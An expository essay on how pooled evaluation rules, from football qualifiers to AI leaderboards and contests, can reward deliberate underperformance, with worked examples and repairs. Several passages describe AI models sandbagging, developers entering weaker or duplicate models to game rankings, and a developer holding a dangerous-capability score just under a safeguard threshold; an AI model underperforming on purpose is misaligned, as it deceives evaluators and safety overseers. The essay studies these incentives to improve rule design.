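# Incentive flaws in pooled evaluation and selection of AI systems and developers

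## What pooled evaluation is, and when a rule rewards doing worse

Pooled evaluation is any method of judging AI systems, or the companies that build them, in which the outcome for one depends on how the others did. A race is pooled, but an exam with a fixed pass mark is not, because a candidate who scores above the mark passes however the others do. Much AI testing is pooled, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one.

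An entrant is whatever the evaluation compares, usually an AI model, or in sport a team or player. The developer is the company or laboratory behind a model, and one developer may have several entrants. The pool is the set of entrants whose results affect one another's outcomes. A pooled rule turns the pool's results into ranks, places, prizes or obligations. A fixed standard is a pass mark that the organiser sets in advance, without regard to other entrants. Underperformance means deliberately doing worse than one could. Writers on sport call it tanking, and in AI models it is also called sandbagging.

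Pooled rules for AI take several forms. On a leaderboard of user votes, such as the website Arena, visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and the operator combines their choices into one ranking. In an elimination contest, the organiser keeps a set number of top entrants and drops the rest. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA (2024) sent the seven best semifinal teams in its AI Cyber Challenge to the final with $2 million each. Under a safety duty measured against rivals, how much caution a developer owes depends on how capable its competitors' models are or how careful those competitors are.

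Under most rules for awarding prizes, a better result helps the entrant, or at least does no harm. The exceptions come from details that a small example can show.

### Three models and three rules

Suppose models A, B and C can score at most 80, 70 and 60 on a test, but each can score lower on purpose.

Pooling alone does not make a rule reward bad results. Under the fixed standard "pass above 65", A and B pass and C fails. Extra points can never turn a pass into a fail, so nobody has a reason to hold back. "The best one wins" is a pooled rule, since a score of 80 wins only if nobody else has 81. A higher score still never hurts an entrant, because it can only move them closer to first place.

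Now take the rule "the top two go on, and the runner-up meets the weaker finalist". Suppose a strong model, S, and a weak one, W, have already advanced from a second pool, where S underperformed and finished behind W. If the organiser pairs each pool's winner with the other pool's runner-up, as is common, the winner of A's pool meets S and the runner-up meets W. Suppose A would beat S 40% of the time and W 70% of the time.

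| A's score | "Pass above 65" | "The best one wins" | "The top two go on, and the runner-up meets the weaker finalist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | passes | wins | first, meets S, 40% chance of reaching the last match |
| 66 | passes | loses to B | second, meets W, 70% chance of reaching the last match |
| 55 | fails | loses to B | third, out |

A does better with 66 than with 80, even if it cares only about the title. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats S 30% of the time and W 60% of the time. With an honest 80, A's chance of the title is 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 25.6%. With 66, it is 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 32.2%. When A finishes second, B has to face S first, and B eliminates S 30% of the time.

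B can reason in the same way. Once A has dropped to 66, B finishes first and is paired with S in A's place, so B would like to drop to 65. Each wants to finish just behind the other, but whichever misjudges and scores below C's 60 is eliminated. For the manoeuvre to work, A has to know roughly what B and C will score and who has advanced from the other pool. Keeping scores secret until every entrant has finished therefore removes much of the temptation without changing the rule.

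The example reflects a general result. *A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) cites a 2017 proof by Vong that, whenever a round lets two or more contestants through, a player can sometimes gain by easing off and taking a lower qualifying place. The theorem concerns contests with a further round in which the opponent matters. South Korea's state project to build a national AI model seems, from its published rules, to have no such round. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the ministry cut four teams to three in August 2026, using a score with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. A third stage is to leave two finalists in February, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), published in October. Neither article describes pairing the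 surviving teams by rank. Without such pairing, a higher score does not lead to a harder opponent, and teams have a clear reason to try because those that advance receive more computing hardware.

### From points to places, and from places to consequences

The third rule ranks entrants in order of their points, with 80 above 70 and 70 above 60, so the ranking is monotonic. In *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems*, a study of football qualifiers, Csató (2020) defines a ranking as monotonic if an entrant with more points always ranks above one with fewer, however the organiser breaks ties. Monotonicity covers only the step from points to places. The problem in the example arises in the next step, because second place is worth more than first.

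A rule is strategyproof if no single entrant can ever gain by doing worse or by reporting falsely. In Csató's formal version, every team ends the group stage with a status of 0 (eliminated), 1 (through to a further round) or 2 (qualified). A team manipulates the system if, with every other result unchanged, it raises its status by letting an opponent score more goals. The system is strategyproof only if no possible set of results gives any team that chance. Because one contrived set of scores is enough for a system to fail, we can infer little from a failure about how often the chance arises in practice. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) remarked that nobody had yet measured the size of the problem in tournament design.

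By Csató's definition, A does not manipulate when it scores 66, because its status after the group stage is 1 either way and only its odds improve. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) separates such cases from more serious ones. A team may prefer to lose because it gains something next season, because a lower place still qualifies and promises an easier opponent, or because a badly designed rule guarantees that it is better off. The study concentrates on guaranteed gains because an easier opponent helps only in expectation. This distinction seems less important for AI, since a developer deciding which version of a model to enter acts on expectations anyway, and the difference between 70% and 40% is large.

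The wider term is incentive-compatible, which describes a rule that makes honest effort, entry and reporting the best choice for participants. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) requires tournament rules to encourage honest performance under any circumstances. *WOMAC* (2025), on forecasting competitions and machine-learning leaderboards, requires that each competitor have an incentive to submit its true predictions, and notes that the standard competition rule fails this requirement when outcomes are noisy.

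Picking the best scorer can reward a worse forecast, even though the rule looks harmless when applied to the scores of 80, 70 and 60. Suppose two forecasters both believe that rain is 70% likely, and the one with the smaller squared error wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie and a coin toss decides, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 80% instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, even though their expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.22. A better final score never hurts a forecaster under this rule, but reporting honestly can lower their chance of winning.

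### One entrant, several entrants, and the make-up of the pool

Rules can fail in three ways that call for different repairs, and a rule can be sound in one respect and broken in another.

On a plain leaderboard, an entrant normally can't gain by doing worse. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models a developer's payoff as its chance of beating each rival, averaged over all rivals and weighted by category, minus the cost of its investment. In this model, every gain in capability raises the chance of winning, so a developer may stop investing when the next improvement costs too much, but it never profits from hiding an improvement it already has. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out later rounds and obligations, which can make doing worse advantageous.

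Entrants that can't gain by doing worse alone can still gain through collusion, an agreement, open or tacit, by which several entrants change their results for joint gain. Under "the best one wins", A on its own can only lose by scoring less than 80. But suppose the prize is a contract worth 10 million dollars to B's developer and 6 million to A's. If B's developer pays A's developer 8 million for A to score 66, both developers are better off and the buyer gets the weaker model. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) uses a narrower test that leaves out payments. Under this test, no group of up to k teams should be able to improve the chances that one of them wins the tournament by fixing the matches among themselves. Its football example is the 1982 World Cup, where many suspect that West Germany and Austria arranged a result that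 advanced both at Algeria's expense.

A single-entrant flaw can also enable collusion. Csató (2018), in *When neither team wants to win*, analysed a football match in which a draw was at least as good for each side as any other result, so neither needed to offer the other anything. The paper traced this situation to qualification rules that were not strategyproof.

A developer can gain by changing which models are in the pool, even when every model performs as well as it can. Suppose the test is noisy, model A reliably scores 80, and model B, whose true level is 70, has a one in five chance of scoring higher than that. If B's developer enters a second copy and the two copies' scores vary independently, the chance that at least one of them beats A is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, developers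 can gain in this way on leaderboards of user votes, because each model collects only a limited number of votes. The added models don't have to be the developer's own. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) recalculated rankings from recorded Arena votes and found that adding copies of unrelated models could raise a chosen model's ranking. Organisers also change the pool. In the Korean contest, the ministry let a startup, Motif Technologies, join after the first round to fill a vacant spot, then eliminated it in the second.

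A fixed standard does not protect against every retry, since a second copy of C might pass 65 by luck. But the copy would not change the results of A and B.

### What depends on the rankings

These flaws matter because people act on the results. Hays and colleagues note that users draw on comparative rankings to choose a model, organisations to buy one and investors to pick a laboratory. Fleisig and colleagues add that rankings affect publicity and, eventually, developers' revenue. Rankings may also affect share prices. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reported that shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose by as much as 42% on a June morning, when its new model stood second on Code Arena's list for front-end web development. The model had come out the week before, so the rise may have been a response to the release and had little to do with the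 ranking.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists in four subfields. All of them distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough aid, and colleagues' advice had more influence on which model they used. Eight researchers don't represent corporate buyers or fund managers, but the interviews are a reason not to assume that moving up one place on a leaderboard directly brings in customers.

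Safety tests can reward a developer for a lower score. If a score above 65 on a test of dangerous capabilities obliges a developer to add costly safeguards, A's developer gains by keeping its score to 64, whatever B and C do. A fixed standard like this creates the incentive even without pooling. If a developer's obligations depend on how it compares with rivals, they may also lighten when a competitor is careless.

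Deliberate losing, or tanking, is best documented in sport. Several North American leagues let weak teams choose first among new players, which gives them a reason to lose late in a season when they have no chance of success. Csató's study of qualifiers cites findings that tanking in the National Basketball Association is noticeable enough to affect betting markets. A run of defeats is weak evidence of tanking, since a team with nothing left to play for may simply lose motivation. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* therefore emphasizes a 2019 study by Fornwagner, which identified a concrete strategy behind the losing in the National Hockey League. At the 2014 Asian Games, a Philippine basketball player shot at his own basket against Kazakhstan, hoping to force overtime and win by a larger margin, but the attempt failed because a rule voids such baskets.

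Even in sport, though, many of the flaws that theorists have found in qualification rules rest on hypothetical results, as *A paradox of tournament seeding* acknowledges about its own examples. There is even less evidence that AI developers exploit such flaws. Hays and colleagues used proofs and simulations, and Fleisig and colleagues used altered copies of real voting data, so both show only what a developer could gain. The idea that a developer would deliberately lose a qualifying round to get an easier opponent is inferred from sport and contest theory. This would also be harder to catch than a thrown match, because a developer can quietly enter a weaker version of its model, whereas a team has to lose in front of spectators.

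## Ranking entrants from different groups against each other

An organiser who can't test every entrant against every other one often splits them into groups. Some places in the next round may then go to the best runners-up, who haven't played each other. If one group has six entrants and another has five, the runners-up have also played different numbers of matches. Football's governing bodies have often corrected for this by ignoring each runner-up's results against the team that finished last in its group, but this can leave a team better off for losing a match.

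In the earlier example, a model dropped to second place to improve its odds of winning the title. Here, an entrant that would otherwise certainly be eliminated can qualify by losing. Csató's 2020 study of football qualifiers explains when this can happen.

### Two rankings, one built on the other

In Csató's model, every entrant plays each of the others in its group twice, and the organiser ranks the group by points. The organiser then takes a set number of entrants from each group, such as the runners-up, and ranks them against each other. Csató calls these entrants the repechage group, and a plainer name for their table is "cross-group ranking". Since most of them have not played each other, the organiser uses results from their own groups, with a further rule to determine which results count. Every entrant in the table must have the same number of counted matches, and if two come from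 the same group, their matches against each other must count.

Both rankings are monotonic, and a higher place never leads to a worse outcome. If each entrant's counted matches were fixed, this would be enough to stop an entrant from gaining by losing, because losing a counted match could only reduce its points. But when the organiser ignores results against whoever finishes last, an entrant that can change who finishes last can also change which of its own results count.

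### A constructed example with four models

Csató demonstrates the flaw with four imaginary football teams, recast here as AI models A, B, C and D. Judges compare each pair of models twice, and a model gets 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The table shows the points each model took from each opponent.

| Model | From A | From B | From C | From D | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
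| A | – | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 1st |
| B | 4 | – | 6 | 1 | 11 | 2nd |
| D | 0 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 | 3rd |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 4 | 4 | 4th |

A wins the group and goes through. B enters the cross-group ranking, where the organiser ignores results against the last-placed model, C. That leaves B with 5 points, 4 against A and 1 against D. If B's only rival for the remaining place comes from a group of three and has 6 points from its four comparisons, B is eliminated.

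Now suppose B deliberately loses one of its two comparisons with C. B drops from 11 points to 8, and C climbs from 4 to 7. B is still second, but C has overtaken D, which is now last with 5 points. The organiser therefore ignores B's poor results against D and counts its results against C, one win and one loss. B now has 7 points, 4 against A and 3 against C, and takes the place.

B can lose the match and still keep second place because it leads C by 7 points. Giving away a win lowers B's total by 3 points and adds 3 to C's, so B would have dropped out of second place if its lead had been 5.

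The same loss has different effects if the organiser counts other results:

| Results that count across groups | B's score if it tries | B's score after losing once to C |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 8 |
| All except those against the first-placed model | 7 | 4 |
| Only those against the first-placed model | 4 | 4 |
| All except those against the last-placed model | 5 | 7 |
| Only those against the third-placed model | 1 | 3 |
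| All except those against the third-placed model | 10 | 5 |
| Only those against the last-placed model | 6 | 1 |

Two rules that seem safe in this group, ignoring results against the third-placed model and counting only results against the last-placed one, fail in another group constructed for the study. In that group, A, B, C and D have 13, 12, 5 and 4 points, and B gains by losing to D because D then overtakes C. B's cross-group score rises from 6 to 9 under the first rule and from 3 to 6 under the second.

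A fixed standard for runners-up wouldn't solve the problem. If runners-up in every group needed 6 points to pass, B would still fail with the 5 it earns honestly and pass with 7. B gets the extra points because different results count, and it benefits from them even without a rival in another group.

### When a system is safe

Csató generalises the example in two theorems about systems whose rankings are monotonic at both levels. By Theorem 3.1, such a system is strategyproof if every group meets at least one of three conditions. The simplest is that the group sends nobody to the cross-group ranking. Another is that the same matches count for each entrant it sends, whatever the group's results, as when the organiser fixes those matches in advance.

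The remaining condition allows the counted matches to depend on the finishing order, but an entrant's matches against higher-ranked opponents must either all count or all be excluded, and the same holds for its matches against lower-ranked opponents. This explains the first three rows of the table above. B can change the order of the models below it, but this makes no difference if its matches against them all count or are all excluded. B could move one of them above itself only by giving up its own place.

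By Theorem 3.2, a system is not strategyproof if, in at least one group, an entrant goes into the cross-group ranking, its counted matches depend only on the finishing order, and some but not all of its matches against higher-ranked or against lower-ranked opponents count. The study gives no formal proof of this theorem. It relies on the four-team examples, with the remark that the same argument works for other group sizes and other places of the compared team. The examples establish the result for groups of four, but for an unusual format it would be safer to construct the failing case directly than to rely on the general statement.

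Neither theorem covers rules under which the counted matches depend on more than the finishing order. Csató constructs one such rule that is safe. It counts only results against the first-placed team, unless some team has lost every match, in which case it counts only results against that team. A runner-up then carries over two wins, the most it could have, and has nothing to gain. A similar rule is not safe. It ignores results against the last-placed team, unless the first-placed team has won every match, in which case it ignores results against the first-placed team instead. No team in the four-team example wins every match, so the exception never applies and B can gain as before.

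### How Bulgaria could have gained from a draw

The European qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup had nine groups of six teams. The group winners qualified, and the eight best runners-up went on to play-offs. FIFA, football's world governing body, confirmed before the end of the group stage that results against sixth-placed teams would not count in the ranking of runners-up.

To test this rule, Csató made up the results of the last two matchdays in Bulgaria's group and kept the real results of its first eight matchdays and of the other eight groups. If Bulgaria beats Luxembourg 1–0 on the final day, it finishes second with 18 points. Luxembourg is level with Belarus on 8 points but has the worse goal difference, so it finishes last and Bulgaria's two wins over it don't count. That leaves Bulgaria with 12 points. Slovakia, the runner-up in another group, also has 12 and a better goal difference,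 so Bulgaria is the worst of the nine runners-up and is eliminated.

If Bulgaria lets in a goal and draws 1–1, it finishes with 16 points. It stays second because Sweden has the same points and goal difference but fewer goals. Luxembourg now has 9 points and moves above Belarus, which finishes last. In the comparison of runners-up, Bulgaria's win and draw against Luxembourg therefore replace its win and loss against Belarus. Bulgaria has 13 points in that comparison, which puts it fifth and sends it through instead of Slovakia. Luxembourg would have little reason to object, since the draw also keeps it from finishing last.

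The scenario was possible with two matchdays left, but very unlikely. Among other things, it required Bulgaria to beat France 8–0 and Belarus to beat the Netherlands 7–0. Sweden finished as the runner-up in that group, according to the final list from UEFA, European football's governing body.

Under Csató's three conditions, a manipulation succeeds only if trying less improves the team's record among the runners-up, the team keeps its place in its own group, and the better record improves its chance of qualifying. His earlier paper *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?* (2017) analyses the qualifiers for the 1996 European Championship, where organisers ignored results against the fifth- and sixth-placed teams. A runner-up could therefore gain by changing which team finished fourth and which fifth. France could have improved its record by scoring two own goals in its last match, against Israel,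 but the better record would not have helped it to qualify.

The gain can also come from goal difference alone. In *World Cup football and game theory*, Dagaev and Sonin (2013) described how Austria might have needed a draw with the Faroe Islands to reach the 2014 World Cup. Austria had beaten the Faroes 6–0, but had only won 4–0 and drawn 0–0 against Kazakhstan. A draw with the Faroes would have left Austria with the same 14 points across groups as a win, but would have replaced a goal difference of 4 against Kazakhstan with one of 6 against the Faroes. They admitted that this was highly unlikely, since Malta would have had to beat both Denmark and the Czech Republic.

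### Nine vulnerable qualifying systems

Csató examined fifteen European qualifying tournaments, beginning with the one for the 1990 World Cup, and found nine vulnerable: the qualifiers for the 1998, 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2018 World Cups and the 1996, 2000, 2012 and 2016 European Championships. In all nine, organisers ignored some group results when they compared teams across groups. In the other six, they either counted every match or made no comparison that affected who advanced. He knew of no team that had tried to exploit the flaw.

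Organisers have since used the rule again in the African qualifiers for the 2026 World Cup. Eritrea withdrew and left one group with five teams, as FIFA confirmed. SuperSport's *Final World Cup 2026 push* explained that, when comparing the nine runners-up, organisers would exclude results against the last-placed team in the groups of six but count all results in the group of five. According to NBC Sports, the African confederation told teams about the exclusion in March 2025 but did not make it public at once. This format meets the conditions of Theorem 3.2, so it has the same flaw as the European ones.

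Withdrawals are a good reason to settle such rules before the first match. An organiser who has to choose mid-contest between leaving the groups unequal and correcting for it may not have time to check how the correction affects incentives.

### Counting every match

When all groups are the same size, the easiest fix is to count every match. Bulgaria would then have had 18 points with a win and 16 with a draw. UEFA could have done this in 2017, because the late admission of Gibraltar and Kosovo had brought all nine groups to six teams. UEFA said it kept the exclusion to offset any imbalance from the late additions. Csató reports that UEFA did drop the exclusion from the elite round of the Under-17 championship, starting with the 2020 edition. The exclusion had led to the match mentioned earlier, in which a draw suited both teams.

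UEFA's worry about imbalance had some basis. The 2026 World Cup has 12 groups of four, and the top two in each group advance along with the eight best third-placed teams (*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, 2026). *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup* (2026) argues that comparing those third-placed teams rewards luck in the draw, because a team with a very weak fourth team in its group can build up its goal difference. In the paper's simulations, third-placed teams with 3 points advanced 67.4% of the time and those with 4 or more almost always did, so goal difference matters a great deal for many teams on 3 points. The number of goals conceded by a fourth-placed team that is already out can therefore decide whether the team above it advances.

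Ranking teams from different groups against each other may also make matches less exciting. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* cites a simulation by Medina in which uncompetitive final group games nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2026 World Cups. Medina attributed the increase mainly to letting third-placed teams qualify and to a change in the tie-breaking rules.

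Organisers can remove some of the luck of the draw by ignoring results against the weakest opponent in each group, but if they choose that opponent by final place, an entrant can influence the choice.

### Two repairs for unequal groups

When the number of entrants doesn't divide evenly into groups, Csató recommends either of two designs. Both rely on seeding, in which the organiser sorts entrants into levels of strength using an earlier ranking, then draws one from each level into every group.

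One design for comparing runners-up across groups chooses before play begins which opponent to ignore. Each runner-up's results against the lowest-seeded team in its group don't count, wherever that team finishes. If the lowest seed comes second, the organiser ignores its results against the next-lowest seed instead. Luxembourg was the lowest seed in Bulgaria's group, so Bulgaria would have had 12 points in the cross-group ranking whether it won or drew, and it would have gained nothing by letting in a goal. The change would have made little difference in 2017, since only two of the nine lowest seeds, Luxembourg and Georgia, avoided last place.

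This design singles out one entrant by name, which Csató concedes may raise ethical concerns. Strong teams may also ease off against an opponent whose matches won't count in the comparison across groups. He considers this a minor drawback because the results still count within the group and the existing rule has much the same problem. But deciding in advance which match to ignore can leave some games with nothing at stake. Csató notes that in the Under-17 case, the last two games in the group would have become unimportant, with serious financial consequences.

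The other design changes the order in which the organiser fills the groups. Usually the organiser places the strongest entrants first, one in each group, and works down to the weakest, so any larger group has an extra weak member. In this design the organiser starts with the weakest and works up, so any larger group has an extra strong member instead.

With 11 models and three groups, for example, each group gets one of the three weakest models, one of the next three, and one of the three after that. The two strongest models then join different groups, making two groups of four and one of three. The winners of the larger groups advance automatically, and their runners-up enter the cross-group ranking with the winner of the smaller group. Each of these three models finished above exactly two others in its group, and only its four comparisons with those two count. In the constructed example,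 B would have 7 points if it made an honest effort and 4 if it lost to C.

One drawback is that the winner of the smaller group isn't sure of a place, even after beating everyone it met. The organiser also ignores results against the strongest entrants, and chance probably plays a larger part because fewer results are compared. Csató raises that objection to a related design that counts only matches against higher-ranked teams.

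Both designs need an earlier ranking that entrants can't manipulate, which may be a problem for new AI models because they have no record. If an organiser only wants to equalise the number of comparisons, it could draw the ignored opponents by lot before testing starts. This would also satisfy Theorem 3.1, as long as the organiser also draws a reserve in case the ignored opponent is the runner-up. However, a random draw wouldn't correct for one group having a weaker last member than another.

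### What this means for AI evaluations

Csató's theorems and examples come from sport, and applying them to AI is an inference. An evaluation would have this flaw if the organiser tested models in separate batches, compared some of them across batches, and let the finishing order in each batch decide which results to count. An organiser might use batches because human comparisons are expensive. The batches can end up unequal when a developer withdraws a model, and leaving out the weakest model in each batch then looks like a sensible correction.

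The AI contests described earlier don't fit this pattern closely. South Korea's contest seems to have had no groups. Models on Arena face different opponents, but the operator doesn't pick runners-up from separate groups.

Deliberately losing to a particular rival would also be harder for a model than for a football team. Bulgaria knows when it is playing Luxembourg, but a model in an anonymous comparison receives only the user's question. Its developer could make it worse in general, but B's manoeuvre requires it to lose only to C.

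A similar flaw could arise when organisers leave out tasks instead of opponents, because a model can identify which task it is working on. Suppose each batch of three models does a coding task and a translation task, and the organiser ignores the task with the lower average score because it looks too hard or faulty. On coding, model B scores 40 and the others score 60 and 65. On translation, B scores 80 and the others both score 35. The averages are 55 for coding and 50 for translation, so the organiser ignores translation and B enters the comparison across batches with 40. If B scores only 20 on coding, the coding average falls to about 48, so the organiser ignores coding and B enters with 80 instead of 40.

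This example is also invented, and the theorems on group qualification don't cover it, but the same remedy applies. The organiser can decide which tasks count before seeing any scores, or remove a faulty task for reasons that don't depend on the entrants' results.

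## Losing now to gain later, through stages, second routes and rating formulas

A draw would have helped Bulgaria immediately, in the same table of runners-up. Under other rules, a loss helps only later, by leading to an easier opponent, leaving a place vacant for the loser to take, or making a rating rise faster. In some cases the gain is certain once the other results are known, but in others losing only improves the odds.

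### Choosing the next opponent

The best-known case is the women's doubles in badminton at the 2012 Olympics. Sixteen pairs played in four groups, and the top two in each advanced to a knockout round whose bracket the organisers had set in advance. One of the favourites unexpectedly came second in its group. In another group, two pairs that had already qualified still had to play each other. The winner would land in the same half of the bracket as that favourite, while the loser couldn't meet the favourite before the final. The Badminton World Federation disqualified four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" (Csató, 2022, *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*).

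Csató also describes a football match between Indonesia and Thailand at a Southeast Asian championship in 1998. Both teams had already reached the semi-finals, where the group winner would have to travel to another city to face the hosts, Vietnam, while the runner-up could stay and play Singapore. An Indonesian defender, Mursyid Effendi, deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined both teams and banned him from international football for life.

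In both cases, as with model A in the opening example, losing improved the odds but did not guarantee a better result. A pair that avoids the favourite can still lose its next match, and the favourite may be eliminated early anyway.

Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, studied competitions in which the top two in each round-robin group advance. He proved that no such competition can be strategyproof if it also meets certain side conditions, which he considers reasonable. According to *A paradox of tournament seeding*, the theorem concerns two qualifying tournaments with no participants in common. Some side conditions are necessary, because choosing the champion by lot would give nobody a reason to lose a match.

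Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, shows that the problem disappears if and only if each group in a multistage tournament sends just its top-ranked player to the next stage. In his model, players compete in groups at every stage, the higher-ranked players in each group advance, and everyone wants to get as far as possible. He considers the problem solved when full effort is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by easing off while the others try, and no equilibrium ranking of the qualifiers is open to manipulation.

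When only one qualifying place is available, a player can't choose between finishing first to face a strong opponent and finishing second to face a weak one. For the opposite direction, *A paradox of tournament seeding* explains that Vong's model fixes in advance how players move into later groups. His proof can therefore use a case in which a player knows that finishing higher would put it in a group where it is sure to be eliminated.

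The result holds even if effort is no burden to the players, and Vong adds that differences between prizes may have little effect on how hard they try. It is therefore doubtful that a bigger prize for the champion would help, since Model A was better off finishing second even though the title was its only goal.

Csató notes that almost all real tournaments let at least two teams per group advance, rather than only the winner. If only winners advance, the organiser needs a separate group for every place in the next round, and the second-best entrant overall is eliminated if it shares a group with the best.

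A milder remedy is to draw the opponents at random after the group stage. Group winners are stronger on average than runners-up, so a team has a reason to finish first and face a random runner-up. But if several favourites finished second, a team with a match still to play might prefer to finish second too and face a group winner. Organisers could also let the best teams choose their opponents, but Csató points out that at the World Cup this would either lengthen the tournament or require extra constraints that make it less fair. The teams that played last would also have an advantage.

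Losing can also benefit a player within a single group. *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments* (Krumer, Megidish and Sela, 2020) models four equally strong players who compete for two identical prizes, in matches where neither player recovers the effort they put in, whoever wins. Depending on the first-round results, a player may get the highest expected payoff by losing in the second round. Csató cites earlier work in which this problem does not occur with only one prize.

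### A vacant place passed on

Losing can guarantee a gain when there are two ways to qualify. If one entrant qualifies both ways, a place becomes vacant, and the rule for reassigning it may reward whoever helped create the vacancy.

Suppose an agency wants two models for a trial and runs two contests, one in coding and one in writing, with the same four entrants. The winner of each contest gets a place. If one model wins both, the runner-up in coding gets the other place. Model A has won the coding contest, and model B came second. In the writing contest, every pair of models meets once, with 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, and only the match between A and B remains.

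| Model | Writing points before the last match | If B beats A | If B loses to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If B beats A, C wins the writing contest, and A and C get the places in the trial. If B loses, A wins both contests and B takes the vacant place, so C misses the trial because of a match it didn't play in. B finishes last in writing either way, so losing doesn't lower its rank there.

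The example adapts one from *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013), which proves that the flaw is general. Its main theorem covers two or more round-robin contests with the same entrants, each awarding at least one place, with at least four entrants and more entrants than places. The theorem assumes that an entrant with a better record of wins and draws finishes higher, and that a vacant place can go to an entrant only if everyone above it in that contest already has a place. For every ranking method and every rule for passing on places that meet these conditions, there are results under which an entrant qualifies if it loses a match but not if it wins.

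In their proof, Dagaev and Sonin construct such results by starting with the contest that would supply the extra qualifier if exactly one place fell vacant. Y takes the last place in that contest, and X finishes just behind. In another contest, X is well out of contention, and its match against Y decides whether Y or Z gets the last place. If X loses, Y qualifies from both contests and X inherits the spare place. If X wins, Z finishes ahead of Y and takes the last place, so no place falls vacant and X does not qualify. The remaining results are arranged so that nobody else qualifies twice. In the example above, B corresponds to X, A to Y and C to Z.

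A safe rule does exist when one contest is a round robin and the other a knockout, as with a football league and cup. Losing a cup match can't help a team, because the loser is eliminated. The organiser only has to pass every vacant place to the league. Suppose the league awards five qualifying places and the cup awards one. If the cup winner finishes in the league's top five, the sixth team also qualifies. Otherwise, only the top five qualify from the league. Either way, the league places go to the five highest teams apart from the cup winner, so no team gains by moving the cup winner up or down the table.

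According to Dagaev and Sonin, 52 of the 53 European countries at the time instead used some variation of a rule that gave the losing cup finalist the vacant place if the cup winner reached the Champions League, Europe's top club competition, through its league position.

A second route into European competition could have given Lokomotiv Moscow a reason to lose to Spartak Moscow on the last day of the Russian league in May 2012. In Dagaev and Sonin's scenario, Lokomotiv finishes sixth whatever it does, and Dynamo Moscow wins the cup. If Lokomotiv wins or draws, Dynamo comes second in the league and enters the Champions League, so the beaten cup finalist, Rubin, takes the cup's place in the Europa League, the second-tier competition. If Lokomotiv loses, Spartak overtakes Dynamo, which drops to third and enters the Europa League itself. Rubin then gets no European place, and Lokomotiv qualifies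 in sixth. The scenario did not occur because Rubin won the cup.

### The Champions League after 2024

UEFA has repeated the mistake several times, according to *Misaligned incentives in sports*. Badly allocated vacancies affected entry to the Europa League until the 2014/15 season, entry to the Champions League for the next three seasons, and Champions League seeding until 2023/24. A general solution had been available since March 2013, when Dagaev and Sonin's paper first appeared.

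The format that began in 2024/25 brought the flaw back by adding European performance spots. The two countries whose clubs did best in Europe the season before each receive one extra place, and Germany had earned one for 2024/25. Germany's top four clubs qualified directly, and the extra place would normally go to the fifth. But Borussia Dortmund had also reached the 2023/24 Champions League final, whose winner qualifies automatically for the next season.

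Under its rules, UEFA fills any vacancy left by the titleholder before it awards the performance spot. If Dortmund won the title and finished fourth, the vacant place would go to the Ukrainian champion, Shakhtar Donetsk. If it won the title but finished fifth, it would qualify as titleholder, and the performance spot would pass to the sixth-placed German club.

*Misaligned incentives in sports* shows the consequences by changing one earlier result, Dortmund's 3–2 defeat by Hoffenheim, to a 4–3 win. With this change, Leipzig is fourth with 64 points and Dortmund fifth with 63 before the last matchday. Eintracht Frankfurt is certain to finish sixth and plays its last match against Leipzig.

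| | Dortmund wins the Champions League final | Dortmund loses the final |
|---|---|---|
| Dortmund finishes fourth in Germany | Frankfurt misses out | Frankfurt misses out |
| Dortmund finishes fifth in Germany | Frankfurt qualifies | Frankfurt misses out |

If Dortmund could still lose fifth place, Frankfurt could ensure that Dortmund kept it by losing to Leipzig. The loss wouldn't guarantee Frankfurt a place, because Dortmund would still have to win the final, but it couldn't do any harm. The badminton pairs took a bigger risk, while model B could guarantee its place. In reality, Dortmund had already secured fifth before the last matchday, so Frankfurt had no such reason to lose.

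The paper proposes two repairs. One is for UEFA to award the performance spots before filling the titleholder's vacancy. Frankfurt would then have nothing to gain, but a rarer problem would remain. The Swiss champion Young Boys, eliminated early in 2024/25, could have hoped for a vacant place the next season. That would have given it a reason to lose to Celtic, which would leave a place vacant if it won the Champions League and, as was likely, also qualified through the Scottish league.

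The other fix gives any vacancy to the next club in the titleholder's own league. This removes the incentive entirely, partly because clubs from the same country can't meet in the league phase of the Champions League. But strong countries would get more places, because they are more likely to produce the titleholder.

### Seeding by past strength, and results carried over

An entrant that has already qualified may still gain by losing, if the loss changes who else qualifies. Many organisers seed the next stage by a measure of past strength. Suppose X, with a rating of 50, has qualified, while Y with 40 and Z with 60 compete for the last place. If X loses to Y and this puts Y through, X is seeded one place higher than if Z had qualified, and may get an easier draw.

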